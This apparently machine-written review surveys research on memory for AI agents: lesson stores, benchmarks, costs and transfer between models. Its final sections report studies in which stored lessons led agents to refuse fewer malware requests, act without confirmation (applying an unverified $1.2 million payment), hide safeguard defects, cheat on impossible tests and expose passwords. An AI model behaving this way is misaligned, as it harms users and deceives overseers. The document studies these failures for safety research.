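ACE divides the document into short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and a third writes a few small changes to the document. Ordinary software merges these changes and can also remove near-duplicates. Because merging leaves the other items unchanged, a bad model output can damage only a small part of the document.

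Small edits also protect against slow losses. If each rewrite of the whole document preserves a given detail 98% of the time, the chance that it survives 50 rewrites is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If each update rewrites one random item in a list of 100, with the same 2% risk of losing the detail when its item is rewritten, the detail has a 99% chance of surviving 50 updates. The detail is more likely to be lost if its item is rewritten often, which is a reason to keep exact values such as account numbers and dates out of entries that a model often revises.

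A team may not notice such losses. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works. They warn that consolidation can remove the one identifier or date a later action needs, while leaving a summary that still does well on general recall tests. They also found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

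Song and colleagues tested several ways of updating the store on WebArena, again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the system writes and updates lessons | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.20% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, only add | 61.30% |
| Compare attempts, only add | 70.10% |
| Compare attempts, edit and merge existing entries | 54.57% |
| Compare attempts, add and delete whole entries (Hippo) | 72.90% |

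The last three rows use the same method of drawing lessons from attempts. Allowing the model to edit and merge entries turned a gain of almost 6 points over no memory into a loss of almost 10. This was worse than never cleaning up the memory. Hippo also has a model write replacement entries, so the problem seems to be frequent or unrestricted revision more than revision itself. But the experiment does not show which changes caused the loss, and a better editing prompt might have prevented some of it.

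### Deleted rules that return

A bad rule can keep influencing an agent after someone deletes it. If the coding agent has followed the rule "never upgrade libraries in the billing program" for a month, its stored records contain a month of submissions with workarounds for old versions, some of which passed the build. A model that extracts lessons from these records may write the same rule again, because the successful submissions left the library versions unchanged.

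Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and describe it as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

The old rule is in the agent's context when it produces a trajectory, and a model later writes a new rule from a set of records that includes that trajectory. The old rule can therefore influence the new one even if the model writing the new rule never sees the old one. In copying, by contrast, the agent repeats a mistake because retrieval has placed the faulty record in its context.

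The experiments compared several kinds of memory on ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop's online store and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of practice tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with the memory frozen. The agents used three open-weight models. The baseline was ReAct, which gives the agent no memory of earlier tasks. AutoRefine is an older system that scores and prunes its stored lessons.

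The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, for the four settings in which some form of memory scored below ReAct. The last column gives the average across all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| | Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.3 | 9.4 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
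| ExpeL | 7.2 | 5.0 | 38.6 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| AutoRefine | 36.3 | 15.3 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Trajectories | 41.6 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Written lessons | 42.7 | 18.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 33.3 | 7.2 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| Anti-Persistence | 54.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 59.9 |

The worst result was ExpeL's on ALFWorld, where its list of insights cut Llama's success by three quarters. The Llama agent given both trajectories and lessons did worse in later rounds, particularly on ScienceWorld. Its attempts there also became shorter, perhaps because it gave up too soon. But memory usually helped. Six existing kinds of memory, including Reflexion, produced 54 results across the nine settings, and only five were below ReAct's. Two of those five shortfalls, for AutoRefine and for trajectories combined with lessons, were small enough to be chance.

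Anti-Persistence, Wang and colleagues' own design, keeps trajectories and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either gives them directly to the agent or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe successful actions, outline a plan, or warn against past failures. The system deletes this guidance after the task, so a faulty rule directly affects only that task, and the next one starts from the records again.

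The system learns which of these four modes to use. It looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and computes a score for each mode $\mu$:

$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

$\hat{r}(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones and a small penalty for each extra model call. $N$ is the number of tasks the system looked up, $n_\mu$ is the number that used this mode, and $c$ sets how much to favour modes with few trials. For example, with $N = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, a mode that averaged 0.7 over five tasks scores 1.04, and one that averaged 0.6 over two tasks scores 1.14. The system would pick the second because it has been tried less. In the tests, the system used the records directly, without written guidance, on 18% to 31% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

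Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings. Of the remaining two, Reflexion led in one by less than a percentage point, and the combination of trajectories and lessons led in the other, Gemma on ScienceWorld (56.3% to 54.1%). Anti-Persistence varied so much between runs on ScienceWorld with Gemma that the order there could easily reverse.

Its lead also depends on a setting that controls how quickly the weight of old rewards decays. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, the default value scored 54.0%. The three other values that Wang and colleagues tried scored between 44.7% and 48.7%, all below the 50.7% from simply storing trajectories. The default was the best value on the same tests used for the comparison, so the lead could be smaller on new tasks.

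The clearest evidence against storing lessons comes from comparing two versions of Anti-Persistence. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one then deleted it and the other saved it for later retrieval. With Llama-4-Scout, saving the guidance reduced the success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. With the stronger Qwen model, it reduced the success rate by 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 points on WebShop.

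This shows that the saved guidance did harm, but direct reuse or crowding could have caused it as easily as error reproduction. The evidence for reproduction is an association between earlier and later lessons. Wang and colleagues labelled lessons as biased according to their associated success rates, and acknowledge that this does not identify what any lesson caused. A direct test would delete a faulty rule from two copies of the store, remove the trajectories made under its influence from only one, and compare how often the rule came back. Even Anti-Persistence can't rule out reproduction, because it keeps those trajectories.

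The results also conflict with earlier ones. Trajectories beat written lessons in seven of the nine settings, whereas ReasoningBank's lessons had beaten trajectories on shopping tasks. Web pages make trajectories very long, which favours lessons, and ten rounds of practice give faulty lessons more time to accumulate. The stores also differed, because the trajectory memory in the ReasoningBank comparison kept only successes. Hippo did best by keeping a small, well-maintained set of lessons. Neither Song and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the other team's system, so it is unclear whether careful maintenance or deleting all guidance works better.

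### Checking notes against the record

Both approaches need something more reliable than the lesson to return to. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) gives an example from the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by beating gym leaders. Two models each had a folder for writing and rereading notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research, describes what they wrote over about 10,000 steps.

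Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 files in 225 folders, often with a separate file for each battle, object or character. The files contained nearly a million characters of text, much of it about facts that soon changed. At one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. It earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters of text and earned four badges. It recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, but left out its money and position, which it could read from the screen.

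The difference in badges is weak evidence that shorter notes help. Fable 5 came out more than a year after Sonnet 3.7 and is a much stronger model, so it would probably have played better with any notes. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic compared only one game per model. A fair test would have the same model play many games with each folder of notes.

In a second example from the game, the model stays the same. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but had recorded it as being on the eastern side. So each time it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the cave. With this note in its memory, it dropped off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached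 Cerulean City.

Anthropic then ran its dreaming process on the same notes. The model compared them with the exact log of the session and corrected the building's location. Starting from the corrected note, Claude went back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single pair of runs, but the effect of the wrong note is easy to trace because Claude kept making the same navigation error. The model could correct the note because the log recorded where the building was. If the wrapper had kept only the notes, another review could have made the wrong location seem better established.

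Anthropic also used dreaming to organise about 350,000 company documents into a wiki. As the process grew from 2 to 128 sessions, the share of grading criteria met by answers to 25 questions rose from 13% to 48%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, gives 53% for search alone and 61% for search and the wiki together. Growth helped in this case, but the wiki was most useful alongside the original documents, and the 8-point gain over search alone is uncertain with only 25 questions. According to the same summary, the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where finding one document was usually enough. Building and maintaining the wiki also takes computation.

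Dreaming is a rewrite by a model, so it could lose details as other rewrites do. According to The Decoder, the version that Anthropic offers to developers saves its results as a new store and leaves the original intact. The developer can therefore go back to the original if the new store turns out worse, provided that someone tests both before deleting the original.

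## How much improvement remains against a fair baseline?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands of poker when its context held everything that had happened in earlier hands. This was one of the two best results in the test. It won 317 when it started every hand with no record of the others. Nearly all of its winnings came from skill it had before the first hand, so the high score is weak evidence that it learned anything while playing.

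### Gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran the poker test and several others. They define gain as the difference between the reward a system earns with its accumulated experience and the reward it earns on the same task from a fresh start:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{memory}} - r_t^{\text{no memory}}$$

The improvement is the score with memory minus the no-memory baseline. An easy task or a strong model raises both scores, so neither should inflate the difference. A rising score over a series of tasks is weaker evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier.

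To compare tasks with different kinds of reward, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}^{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{no memory}}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest average reward a system could earn. A normalised gain of 0 means memory did not help, 1 means it raised the reward to the maximum, and a negative value means it lowered the reward. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.551 on a database task with memory and 0.205 without, out of a maximum of 1, so its normalised gain was $0.346/0.795 \approx 0.44$. The share saved in Continual-ARC is the same quantity if the reward is the unspent part of the budget.

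### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, which is unrelated to CL-bench, has 301 problems in six series. The problems in each series share hidden structure that a model could not know from its training but can work out from earlier problems. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

| Series | Problems | What the agent can discover | Reward |
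|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have a transmitter, even if it is silent now | Overlap with the spectrum really in use |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two Python libraries | Where the relevant code and tests are | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets on an invented disease | How patients' traits affect survival | Accuracy beyond a single estimate for everyone |
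| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean | Correct answers with few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each of three opponents bets | Winnings |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | Accuracy of the forecast |

The database contains Amazon product reviews and has traps that are common in real databases. For instance, electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. After question 20, the researchers added a column of updated electronics prices but left the old one in place, so an agent that trusted its notes would keep using outdated prices. Poker opponents also change during the series, and two return later, which tests whether the agent still knows how to play against them.

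### Plain history against dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues compared several memory systems. The simplest keeps the whole conversation in the context and drops text only if the window overflows. It writes no lessons and retrieves nothing. They compared it with a notepad that the model updates as it works; Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant; and ACE, which updates a list of lessons after each problem. They also tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep one long conversation and shorten it when necessary.

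Of the 12 combinations of system and model, plain history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, at 25.4%. Claude Code with the same model came second, at 23.9%. The best combination therefore left about three quarters of the possible improvement unrealised.

Five systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.4, which makes them easier to compare. The table leaves out one of them, Codex, because the researchers ran it only once on most series. The figures below for each series are normalised gains in per cent, derived from the published totals. The cost is for one run through all six series.

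| | Plain history | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Patient survival | −2 | −3 | −48 | 13 |
| Database questions | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
| Poker | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales forecasts | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 |
| Average gain | 20.1 | 20.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Cost | $18.4 | $18.3 | $14.3 | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory on most tasks. This holds for total reward with GPT-5.4, where plain history beat the notepad in all six series, and Mem0 and ACE in four each. But Mem0 matched plain history on average gain and did better on bugs and database questions. A more cautious reading is that no dedicated memory system clearly improved on keeping the history, and that ACE did much worse at more than three times the cost.

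The baselines are too noisy to support a finer ranking. The researchers ran most systems five times with memory but only once without. On patient survival, GPT-5.4 without memory scored anywhere from 0.38 to 1.38, depending on the system it was the baseline for. The notepad's 48% loss is measured from the highest of these baselines. ACE's 13% gain is measured from the lowest, even though its final score (0.76) was below that of plain history (0.96). The systems' different prompts may explain some of this spread, but chance probably explains some too. Within each series, the published error margins for gain are the same as those for reward, so they omit the baseline's uncertainty. Without the survival series, the notepad's average gain would be 19%.

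The benchmark's website, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, also lists somewhat different averages from the paper. Plain history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie for the highest average there at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 averages 22.4% and plain history 18.9%.

The gains depend heavily on the kind of task. For the leading system, plain history with Sonnet 4.6, they were 71% on sales forecasts, 23% to 25% on radio monitoring, bugs and database questions, 7% on patient survival and 3% on poker. In the sales series, the agent receives only one store's figures for one year at a time, and the older files disappear. An agent with memory keeps the data that the baseline loses, so it can do better without drawing any general lesson. Keeping facts also helps in radio monitoring, where the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone silent. Memory helped least in poker and the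 survival studies, where the agent has to turn a record of past events into a strategy or a model of how traits affect patients.

Five of the 12 systems won less at poker with memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's winnings fell from 317 big blinds to 115 when it kept a notepad.

In one sales run, the agent decided from a single year's score that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast that sales would rise from 321 to 580. In a survival run, the agent dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to a different study and gave them all the same estimates, ignoring its notes from earlier studies on the traits that defined those groups.

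Asawa and colleagues tested whether systems learn general structure or only adapt to current conditions. They measured the gain on the first problem after a change, such as a new opponent, separately from the gain on later problems. ACE and plain history with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on these first problems. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 did best on them, so written notes may carry over to new conditions better than raw history. This evidence is thin because the database series has only one change.

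The benchmark favours plain history because none of its series has more than 120 problems. Keeping everything becomes expensive or impossible over thousands of problems. The tests also did not include any method that trains the weights, or Hippo and Anti-Persistence, which did better than older memory systems in their own developers' experiments.

### Anthropic's result on the database questions

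In November 2026, Anthropic published new scores on the database series. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and that Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without. If the maximum is 1, as in the original benchmark, both models had a normalised gain of about 53%, compared with 44% for Claude Code using the older Sonnet 4.6.

Part of this improvement may come from better notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that Sonnet 4.6 stored unchecked guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the process of learning from a wrong answer, and its memory files contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps in the database. The report adds that forcing a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory.

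These scores do not overturn the original finding. They cover one of the six series, and Claude Code and Mem0 had already beaten plain history on that one. Anthropic used a model with no memory as its baseline, so the scores don't show whether the notes did better than the full history would have. Anthropic was also testing its own models, so the results need independent replication.

Better models may have raised scores more than memory has. Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.16 and 0.21 on this series without memory. If Anthropic used the same set-up, newer models without memory now score higher than the best system in the original test did with it. Memory added about 0.18 to Opus 5.5's score, while the improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without memory was more than twice as large.

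### Moving a store to another model

If an agent's learning is in its memory store, it should transfer to another model along with the store. Tablan and colleagues tested this by swapping the stores of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 after each model had made four attempts at the 97 banking tasks.

The first comparison was between lessons written from a verdict of right or wrong and lessons written from the verdict plus the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Mistral succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it wrote lessons from verdicts alone, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. The corrections helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with 5 for verdicts alone. However, lessons based on corrections were less reliable. After solving a task, Mistral solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with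 88% when it had learned from verdicts alone.

The researchers froze the stores built from corrections before the swap. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9%, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4%. Neither model's weights changed, so the improvement must have come from the text and the agent's access to it.

Mistral did about 5 points better with Claude's finished store than with its own. It scored 28.9% with Claude's store, and with its own it solved 23 of 97 tasks (24%) on the fourth attempt at each. Averaging all attempts with its own store gives 17.0% and a gap of about 12 points, but that average includes early attempts, when the store was nearly empty.

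The result also depends on the model that reads the store. Claude solved 48 of the 97 tasks (49%) on its fourth attempt, when its store was almost complete. Mistral solved 29% with the finished store. The lessons were nearly the same, so most of this difference probably comes from what the two models could already do. A company that changes models can keep its lessons, but it cannot expect the new model to do equally well with them.

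These stores contained a lot of information from outside the agent. After a failure, the model received the right actions and rewrote them as a rule about when to take them. The swap therefore shows that one model can use solutions that another wrote down, but it does not test whether lessons a model worked out alone would transfer. The rules are more general than saved answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently in each conversation and the agent has to recognise the situation.

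The lessons did not noticeably help with other tasks. Each model attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the end of that first round its store held lessons from most of the other tasks. Even so, Mistral solved 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory, and Claude solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues suspect the lessons didn't help more because each banking task depends on its own rule. They ran each condition only once.

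### Saved skills and borrowed context on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games with hidden rules. Agents score higher when they complete levels in fewer actions, and they can apply what they learn on a game's early levels to its later ones. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent built for this kind of learning. "Harness" is another word for the wrapper around a model.

Continual Harness starts each game with very little information and no knowledge of the rules. As it plays, it edits its own instructions, a memory of facts and possible rules, a library of skills written in Python, and a set of helper agents. At regular intervals, and whenever the agent completes a level or loses, a separate model call rereads the raw record of the game and corrects all four without restarting the game. Each memory entry has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule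 the agent has confirmed repeatedly).

Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the 25 public games with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and cost $774 in total. Saved skills produced 62% of its actions. In one of its best games, the agent worked out the rules in the first levels and then cleared later ones with far fewer actions.

The 62% shows how often the agent used its skills, but not how much they helped. Without the library, the model might have chosen many of the same actions by thinking each one through, which would have taken more computation. To measure the gain, Karten would need to run the same agent on the same games and delete its skills and notes after every level.

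He instead compared it with Hermes, a different wrapper running on the same model, which scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Hermes also wrote useful programs but usually discarded them. Only 0.07% of its 18,717 tool calls saved a skill or a memory, while 86% ran code. Reuse therefore plausibly accounts for much of the difference in cost.

Other differences could also affect the comparison. Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness (70 compared with 64), but on those levels it took an average of 15.3 times as many actions as people, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. Continual Harness stopped a game when the agent had used more than five times as many actions as people on a level, so it could not complete a level very inefficiently. Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Each agent played each game only once.

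The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found a larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. Both scores date from the same day, so a newer model does not explain the 37-point gap.

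The gap shows how much a wrapper can matter, but it is not evidence that written lessons help. Context management determines what the model can still see as a session gets longer. A model may fail a level because the wrapper dropped an observation it needed, and better context management can prevent this without any written lessons. The foundation also did not compare an empty store of lessons with a full one.

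If a study compares a memory system with a model in a simpler wrapper, some of the apparent benefit of the lessons may come from better handling of the context. A fair test keeps the same wrapper and empties only the memory. It also needs tasks with room for improvement, because lessons could add almost nothing to a baseline score of 99.9%.

### Faults in memory tests

Many memory tests don't require a memory system. Jiang and colleagues point out that several popular benchmarks fit inside a modern context window. The conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark of 35-session dialogues, take up about 20,000 tokens, and the material in MemBench takes up about 100,000. A model with a 128,000-token window can read either in full. The larger version of LongMemEval has more than a million tokens and would not fit.

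They propose testing every memory system against the same model with all the material in its context:

$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{memory system}} - \text{Score}_{\text{full context}}$$

A system can have a large gain over no memory and still have a negative $\Delta$, which means the user would have got better answers by keeping everything. On Continual Learning Bench, this was true of ACE and the notepad with GPT-5.4. A memory system with a negative $\Delta$ can still be useful if it is faster or easier to update.

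Scoring is another source of error. Many studies use F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The build server rejects mismatched files". The answer "Submissions fail when the two versions disagree" is right but shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{6 + 7} \approx 0.15$$

The answer "The build server accepts mismatched files" is wrong but shares five of six words, and scores $10/12 \approx 0.83$.

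Jiang and colleagues compared F1 with grades from GPT-4o mini for six memory systems on LoCoMo. A-MEM scored 0.116 on F1 but about 0.5 with the model as judge. The rankings changed less than the scores, since systems only swapped places with a neighbour. Jiang and colleagues consider the judge more reliable because its ranking stayed almost the same under three grading prompts. But a consistent ranking can still be inaccurate, and all three prompts used the same judge model.

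Which system ranked first also depended on the prompt. The three prompts each came from the developers of a different memory system. MAGMA and Nemori each ranked first under their own developers' prompt. MAGMA also ranked first under the third prompt, although some of its developers helped make this comparison.

Some measures can hide learning completely. The banking benchmark that Tablan and colleagues used reports the share of tasks that an agent solves on every one of several attempts. An agent that fails a task once, writes a lesson and then solves it three times scores zero over the four attempts, the same as an agent that never solves it. Mistral scored 3.1% on this measure whether it had no memory, verdicts or corrections. The measure suits a system that should be reliable from the start, but tracking learning requires a score for each attempt.

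Results from one model may not hold for another, partly because a memory system relies on its model to write entries in a strict format. Nemori's memory operations had format errors 17.9% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 30.4% with Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller open-weight model. Its answer score fell from 0.781 to 0.447. Jiang and colleagues counted errors that the software could recover from, but they warn that failed writes can corrupt a store while the agent still converses normally. SimpleMem, a less structured system, had format errors in only 4.8% of operations with Qwen, but its answers were worse than Nemori's with both models.

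### What memory costs

Retrieval is supposed to save money and time by shortening the model's input. On LoCoMo, most of the memory systems that Jiang and colleagues tested answered faster than a model with the full conversation in its context, which took 1.73 seconds per question. Nemori took 1.13 seconds and MAGMA 1.46. MemoryOS, which moves information between several levels of storage, took 32 seconds, nearly all of it for retrieval.

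These times leave out the work of building the store. A-MEM needed 15 hours. Nemori needed 3.25 hours and about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for SimpleMem. Nemori answers each question about 0.6 seconds faster than using the full conversation, so it would have to answer almost 20,000 questions to make up the time spent building its store. The build time matters less if the system builds the store overnight, but the operator still pays for the tokens, and pays again whenever the system reorganises the store.

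On Continual Learning Bench, a cheaper model with plain history was often better value than a dedicated memory system. Asawa and colleagues measured a normalised gain of 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, at a cost of $7.60 for all six series. ACE with GPT-5.4 had about half that gain and cost eight times as much. Gemini's final scores were also slightly higher on average.

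## Can stored lessons weaken a model's safeguards?

A coding agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 159 of 160 requests to write malicious software. After it had stored strategies from ordinary bug fixing in its memory, it refused 87. Nobody had changed its weights or stored a harmful instruction. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported this result and others like it in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, and later work has found similar effects in newer models.

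### How past successes become precedents

A store built from graded attempts contains lessons about whatever the grader scores. Suppose the coding agent normally asks a person before it deletes old build files, but one day it deletes them without asking. The build passes, and the build server doesn't score whether the agent asked, so the wrapper records a success. The resulting lesson may recommend deleting without asking.

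Scoring harm as well might not help, because harm is rare. If skipping the question causes damage once in 200 tasks, the chance that 20 tasks pass without any damage is

$$0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$$

so the early record will probably show that asking was a waste of time. Refusals are missing for a simpler reason. In a run of ordinary tasks, refusing is never the right answer, so the store fills up with examples of carrying out requests.

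The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a benchmark can miss this kind of drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for choosing updates may also have shifted.

### Fewer refusals after harmless work

Shao and colleagues had their agent work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies. They then put those strategies in its context and gave it the 160 malicious requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the other 25%, so the increase in working malware was smaller than the fall in refusals.

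A second experiment gave seven models a memory of past customer interactions and their ratings. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned high ratings before but was bad for the user or the business. They never did so without the memory. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand to create a conflict, so the figure is not an estimate of how often such histories arise. In a simulation where the memory grew by itself, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds too freely.

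The malware experiment could not rule out that any long addition to the context would have weakened the refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ReasoningBank. Agents built up memories from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests with either the retrieved lessons or extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out in a web browser (BrowserART) and in a simulated household (SafeAgentBench).

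| | Browser: no memory | Lessons | Same length, no lessons | Household: no memory | Lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

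Length explains little of the change. Retrieving more lessons at once made behaviour less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases where a safe response had become unsafe. In most of them, the lessons had given the agent a way to carry out the task, such as opening a container and placing something in it. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Those agents may have looked safe before only because they could not issue a valid command. Part of the measured loss of safety therefore comes from agents becoming more competent, but users would still experience more harmful actions.

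### Newer models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests on recent models. Agents first carried out minor chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note about the user. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent was given a high-stakes task with a hidden problem. One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

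In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating tests that were out of date. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a defect in a safeguard. They could not edit the code, so the correct response was to leave the failing test alone and report the defect. A third experiment used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The first four columns are percentages, and the last is the change in percentage points.

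| | Acts without checking: no memory | With note | Hides a defect: no memory | With note | Change in cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 11 | 78 | +4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 58 | 12 | 77 | +19 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 39 | 3 | 82 | +16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 41 | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1 |

The first two columns cover everyday tasks, and the results for coding tasks were similar. Newer models were better at ignoring a permission that did not apply, but this improvement did not extend to cheating, which rose from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the strongest evidence against a general problem, but many of its ImpossibleBench runs hit a message limit and were counted as honest. Among the runs that finished, its cheating rose from 22% to 34%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, hid defects in 96% of cases with notes and 36% without.

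Memory also shifted the models' judgment of other people's work. After users complained about feedback that was too kind, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations to which the original exchange $H$ really applies, and $\text{sc}(m)$ those that the note $m$ claims to cover. Writing goes wrong when

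$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

meaning that the note covers some situation that the exchange did not. In a sample of 599 notes, a judge model rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction. Reading can go wrong too. A raw transcript has exactly the scope of the exchange, yet Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in 34% of everyday tasks after reading one. Keeping records instead of written lessons therefore reduces the risk for most of these models without removing it.

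The scenarios were all deliberately outside the notes' scope, and each session loaded its note automatically. The rates therefore show how strongly a misplaced note can affect an agent's behaviour, but not how often an agent would encounter one in ordinary use.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's violations change as its memory gradually accumulates. Simply counting violations over time would have been misleading. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, they also rose for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore froze the memory at intervals and gave the agent the same requests each time. In one experiment, agents had a stored workflow that exposed passwords, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes. More notes led to more exposed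 passwords in all seven combinations of model and wrapper, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Haiku 4.5. Each test had only 20 requests, so GPT-5.4's highest rates in two wrappers, 10% and 30%, amount to two and six failures.

### What clearing the store undoes

Stored lessons change the system's behaviour without changing the model itself. With an empty store, the wrapped policy is the same as the base policy, so clearing the store must restore the model's original refusals. The no-memory results show that this original behaviour was mostly safe.

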